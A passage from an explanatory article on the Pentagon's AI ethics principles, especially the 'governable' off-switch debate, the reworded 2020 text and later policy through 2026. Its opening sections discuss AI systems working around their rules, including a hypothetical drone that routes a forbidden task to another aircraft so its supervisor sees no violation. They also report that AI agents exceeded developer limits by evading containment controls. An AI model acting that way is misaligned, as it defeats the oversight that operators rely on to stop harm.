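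This was Medin's most important caveat to his own proposal. He had described the off switch as ordinary engineering, and it largely is for a vehicle or a weapon with a clear physical limit. But for software acting inside other people's networks, engineers may not know which actions to forbid.

### Medin's supervisor against Hillis's worry

Medin's design answers part of Hillis's objection. Hillis had watched AI systems find ways around his rules. More rules of the same kind may not help if they are part of what the system learns, or if the system can alter the software that enforces them. A separate processor keeps the rule where the AI can't change it, and blocks the AI's bad commands as long as it has no other route to the controls.

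That condition is hard to meet, and a system can also obey a rule while defeating its purpose. If the drone's AI has learned to get pictures of a site across the border and can send requests to other aircraft, it might have one of them fly there instead. The processor on the first drone would detect no violation. Engineers could add a rule against such requests, but they would have to think of it first, and in Hillis's experience these systems do things their designers did not anticipate.

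In 2025 and 2026, AI agents repeatedly exceeded limits that their developers had set, sometimes by getting around the controls meant to contain them. This makes Hillis's worry more concrete. It strengthens the case for Medin's physical separation, but also for doubting that any fixed set of rules will be complete.

A human with an off switch can recognize a harm that nobody described in advance, which an if-then program cannot do. An operator who sees the ambulance on the screen can stop the mission. But the operator has to be watching, understand what is happening and act in time. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* argued that AI-based weapons attract special attention because their speed and precision make them indispensable in modern warfare. That speed also gives a person less time to intervene. The board accepted that humans "cannot be 'in the loop' all the time",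 given the scale of interactions, the time and the cost.

The members differed in emphasis. Schmidt told reporters that there was a line the military should not cross, which he described as "human control, human responsibility". McQuade thought that whether a person or a machine deactivated the system was "probably not as relevant" as the general principle that one or the other must do so. Medin's remarks are closer to McQuade's, since Medin concentrated on how to build a reliable automatic switch.

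An automatic off switch is better for dangers that are fast and easy to define, like the border crossing, and a human one is better for slower dangers that nobody foresaw. Under the approved wording, the Pentagon may choose either. For a system that could kill people or start a conflict, requiring both would be safer wherever a human could still act in time.

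## Adoption in February 2020 and the principles since

The board could only make recommendations, so people who wrote about its principles in late 2019 mostly asked what the Pentagon would do with them. Klare thought the board had sought a middle course, opening the way to more military AI while reassuring skeptics, and said the fate of the recommendations was unknown. Brookings was more hopeful. It expected the department to carry out a substantial number of the recommendations and especially liked the plan to classify AI uses by risk. *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the principles as a milestone but warned that the harder work lay ahead. It said the principles would need strong leadership from the Joint AI Center, support from senior officers and more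 technical experts inside the department.

The larger doubt was about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Brookings pointed out that the board had not made the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" any more precise. The Arms Control Association, which publishes Klare's articles, had asked the board to require human control over all weapons systems and to have autonomous systems deactivate automatically if they lost contact with their operators. The approved text required neither, though the second request shows that arms control advocates also saw a use for the kind of automatic switch Medin described.

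The board had partly answered both complaints in advance. Its first recommendation was that the Joint AI Center advise the Secretary of Defense on how to make the principles lasting policy. Directive 3000.09 already covered autonomous weapons, and board members explained that they meant to address only new questions that the existing framework might not cover, according to the Department of Defense. The board also wrote that it did not intend the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

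Brookings hoped the report could start a conversation with the department's critics, since both sides wanted to prevent out-of-control weapons. But the Pentagon would be satisfied with a weapon that reliably chose and killed the right targets, while the campaigners wanted a treaty to ban even such a weapon.

### The adopted text

Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, announced on 24 February 2020 that Secretary of Defense Mark Esper had ordered the department to adopt the five principles. The department's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, named the Joint AI Center as the focal point for coordinating their implementation. The department kept the names of all five principles but reworded the text of each.

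| Principle | The board's text | The adopted text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible | "Human beings" exercise judgment and are responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" exercise "judgment and care" and are responsible for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to "avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people | Deliberate steps to "minimize unintended bias" |
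| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the technology and how the department develops and operates it | "Relevant personnel" understand these things |
| Reliable | Tests of "safety, security, and robustness" within a "domain of use" | Tests of "safety, security, and effectiveness" within "defined uses" |
| Governable | Systems avoid "unintended harm or disruption" and allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | Systems avoid "unintended consequences", and there is an "ability to disengage or deactivate" them |

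The department also replaced the board's "should" with "will" throughout, which turned recommendations into commitments.

The board's "equitable" principle called for deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people, so the goal was to have no such bias. The adopted text says "minimize", which allows some bias to remain. Suppose that software for labeling drone video mistakes civilians for fighters in 6% of cases in one region and 2% elsewhere. An engineer who used the available data to cut the higher rate to 4% could say that the bias was now minimal, but the remaining gap would still be a failure under the board's wording. No system that learns from data is likely to be free of bias, so "minimize" is a standard the department can meet. The adopted text is also broader in one respect, because it covers all unintended bias and not just bias that harms people.

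The change to "governable" removed the words that the board had added on the day of its vote, after Danny Hillis argued for a human off switch. The adopted phrase is almost the same as the one in the October draft. It no longer mentions a human, and it drops the word "escalatory", which had pointed designers to the danger that worried the board most. Medin had told reporters that the draft already let a human disengage a system. If that is right, the deletion took away no power that anyone had. The board's wording had not guaranteed a human switch either, since an automatic one alone was enough to satisfy it.

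Some readers nevertheless took it to require a human override. The Washington Times (2020) reported a blanket policy that a human monitor could override the technology at all times. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, wrote that human operators must have the ability to deactivate a system, although the department had promised only that the ability would exist.

Two less noticed changes may matter as much. The department removed the word "outcomes" from the first principle, although CNAS had singled out responsibility for outcomes as its most important part. Existing law still holds people and the state responsible for many outcomes, but the principle now covers only development, deployment and use. The department also weakened the text by replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness". A system can be effective in expected conditions but not robust enough to cope when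 they change, which was the problem with the hypothetical navigation system that Amanda Askell described at Stanford.

The only official explanation on record is general. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who by then directed the Joint AI Center, said that lawyers had made most of the changes to suit the department's language, and that the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's advice. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reported this and warned that the loss of "human or automated" could be contentious, but it gave no specific reason for that change or for "minimize". Shanahan pointed instead to "traceable", where "relevant personnel" is broader than "technical experts". He was right that the new wording is broader, since it can include the commander who uses a system. This partly answers Marta Kosmyna's question about whether commanders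 would understand their algorithms.

Lucy Suchman, who had also spoken at Stanford, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and said that "appropriate" was open to many interpretations, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. Her point about the word is hard to dispute, since nobody had defined it. Shanahan replied that the principles were broad on purpose, because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers. He also said that the principles were helping the Pentagon regain support from the technology industry. Shanahan himself called writing them "the easy part", and whether they were more than a gesture depended on what the department did next.

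### From principles to policy, 2020 to 2025

Shanahan had already hired an AI ethicist for the Joint AI Center. He promised guidance for buyers, technical safeguards, measures to reduce risk, and training. Klare noted that the department was meanwhile requesting $800 million from Congress for the center and Project Maven, and he thought purchases of AI weapons were moving much faster than the ethics work.

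After the change of administration in 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a Department of Defense memo, which dates their adoption to 21 February 2020, three days before the announcement. Around this time, people in the department began to say "responsible AI". Heather Roff, who had drafted the board's text, recalled in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*, a March 2026 radio program, that they did so because "AI ethics principles" was a mouthful. A system with the new label was supposed to satisfy the principles.

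In 2022 the department issued its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which the Department of the Air Force describes as a plan for governance, workforce development and the management of AI systems throughout their life cycle. The same year, a new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) absorbed the Joint AI Center and inherited its double role of promoting AI and checking it. According to CDAO's *Responsible AI*, the office turned the principles into policy, tools and training for the rest of the department.

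The principles gained the most force in January 2023, when the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 to require that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with them and with the 2022 strategy. The board had written the principles to fill gaps around the directive, and now they were part of it. The revision still did not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". As Roff explained in 2026, the directive requires approvals and testing, but it does not stop the military from buying and using a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself.

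The United States also promoted these ideas internationally in a 2023 political declaration on military AI, which builds on the principles and the autonomy policy. According to an article published by the 315th Airlift Wing, the declaration covers AI used in payroll, recruiting and promotion as well as in weapons.

### The 2026 strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, in which Secretary Pete Hegseth sought military "AI dominance". A section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" redefines responsible AI. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" Hegseth wanted to remove. In February, Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy did not mention the 2020 principles and judged that the Pentagon was "de-emphasizing,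 if not abandoning" the ethical use of AI.

Hegseth ordered two changes that bear directly on the principles. He wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less objective, and told the CDAO to set objectivity benchmarks within 90 days. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses, and told officials to add "any lawful use" language to contracts, according to the memo as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*.

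Roff thought the attack on ideology indirectly treated "equitable" as one of the "woke" principles, and said this was a misreading because the drafters had been concerned with mathematical bias, as when software pushes pay raises in a direction nobody intended. On this reading, Hegseth's demand for objectivity partly overlaps with the old principle, because a model that is consistently wrong about one group of people is not objective.

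None of this formally repealed the principles. Hegseth's strategy left them out, but the 2023 directive still applied them to weapons. Roff said in March that people in the Pentagon were still discussing responsible AI, though under more pressure to deploy prototypes quickly. The principles are probably still formally in force, but the department's leaders no longer promote them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human oversight. On 27 February, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. The US military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran a day later, according to WBUR, and OpenAI agreed to its own Pentagon contract.

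Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had taken part in the board's closed discussions in 2019. In 2026 he argued, among other things, that current AI was "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, a concern the board would have recognized. But the principles could not have settled the dispute, because they prohibit neither of the uses that Anthropic ruled out. They also let the department decide whether a system is reliable enough, and Anthropic wanted a limit that the department could not lift by itself. In 2018, by contrast, Joshua Marcuse had said the Pentagon needed a commitment that American engineers could check.

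Roff had doubts about Anthropic's position too. If "fully autonomous" means a weapon that launches itself and decides to go to war, Roff said, no military has one or wants one. If it means one that finds and attacks a target after a person launches it, such weapons already exist. Roff found it harder to judge systems that stay out for a day, a week or a month and might learn "new tricks" while nobody is watching.

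In the war in Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that the Maven Smart System, the successor to the project Google left, had led to the strike because it held old information. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reported Baker's account and also mentioned speculation that Claude was involved. If Baker is right, the software worked as designed, so neither a person nor an automatic off switch would have had any misbehavior to stop. The relevant principle is "traceable", which calls for data sources that people can audit.

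### Congress and the directive

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The memorandum put at risk the main rule that made the principles binding for weapons. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the update should be modest because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

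In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its version of the 2027 defense bill, which would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traced most of the language to a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with large parts from another by Mark Kelly. Kelly voted against the whole defense bill because of its cost and what he saw as the administration's lack of transparency about the war.

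The committee went further than the board had. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but listed what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor it
- a means of intervening or ending an operation
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of how it selected targets

Manual control is close to what Hillis had wanted in 2019, and under the committee's proposal an automatic cut-off would not be enough. It also proposed a database of failures and near misses, and a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The tests it called for would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

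A law would be harder to undo than a directive, which the executive branch can revise or waive without Congress. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more freedom by directing the department to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues. Congress was still working on the annual defense bill in early December, so the Senate language had not become law. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that Pentagon officials had already set deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

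### The board and Medin's membership

Eric Schmidt and several other members of the board that wrote the principles finished four-year terms in September 2020, and Mark Sirangelo became chair, according to ExecutiveGov's *Mark Sirangelo Succeeds Eric Schmidt as Defense Innovation Board Chair* (2020). On 30 January 2021 the new Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, suspended dozens of advisory boards and relieved hundreds of appointees, after the outgoing administration had placed Trump loyalists on many of the panels. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2021) praised his decision in a letter. Government Executive's *Mike Bloomberg Named Chair of Defense Innovation Board* (2022) reported the board's return under Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York.

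Hegseth merged the Defense Innovation Board with the older Defense Science Board in January 2026. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented this as an end to "indecisive overlapping groups". The new board held a three-day meeting, closed to the public, in Huntsville, Alabama, that May, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

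Medin's departure date is uncertain. The minutes of the Defense Innovation Board for 5 March 2020, its first public meeting after the Pentagon adopted the principles, list twelve voting members. Medin is not among them, so he missed the meeting, but he may still have been on the board. The Pentagon had announced his appointment in July 2016, so a four-year term like Schmidt's would have ended in 2020 or soon after. If he was still a member in January 2021, Austin's order probably ended his service.

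Medin appears not to have commented publicly on the principles since he spoke to reporters in October 2019, including on the removal of "human or automated" from the text he had voted for.
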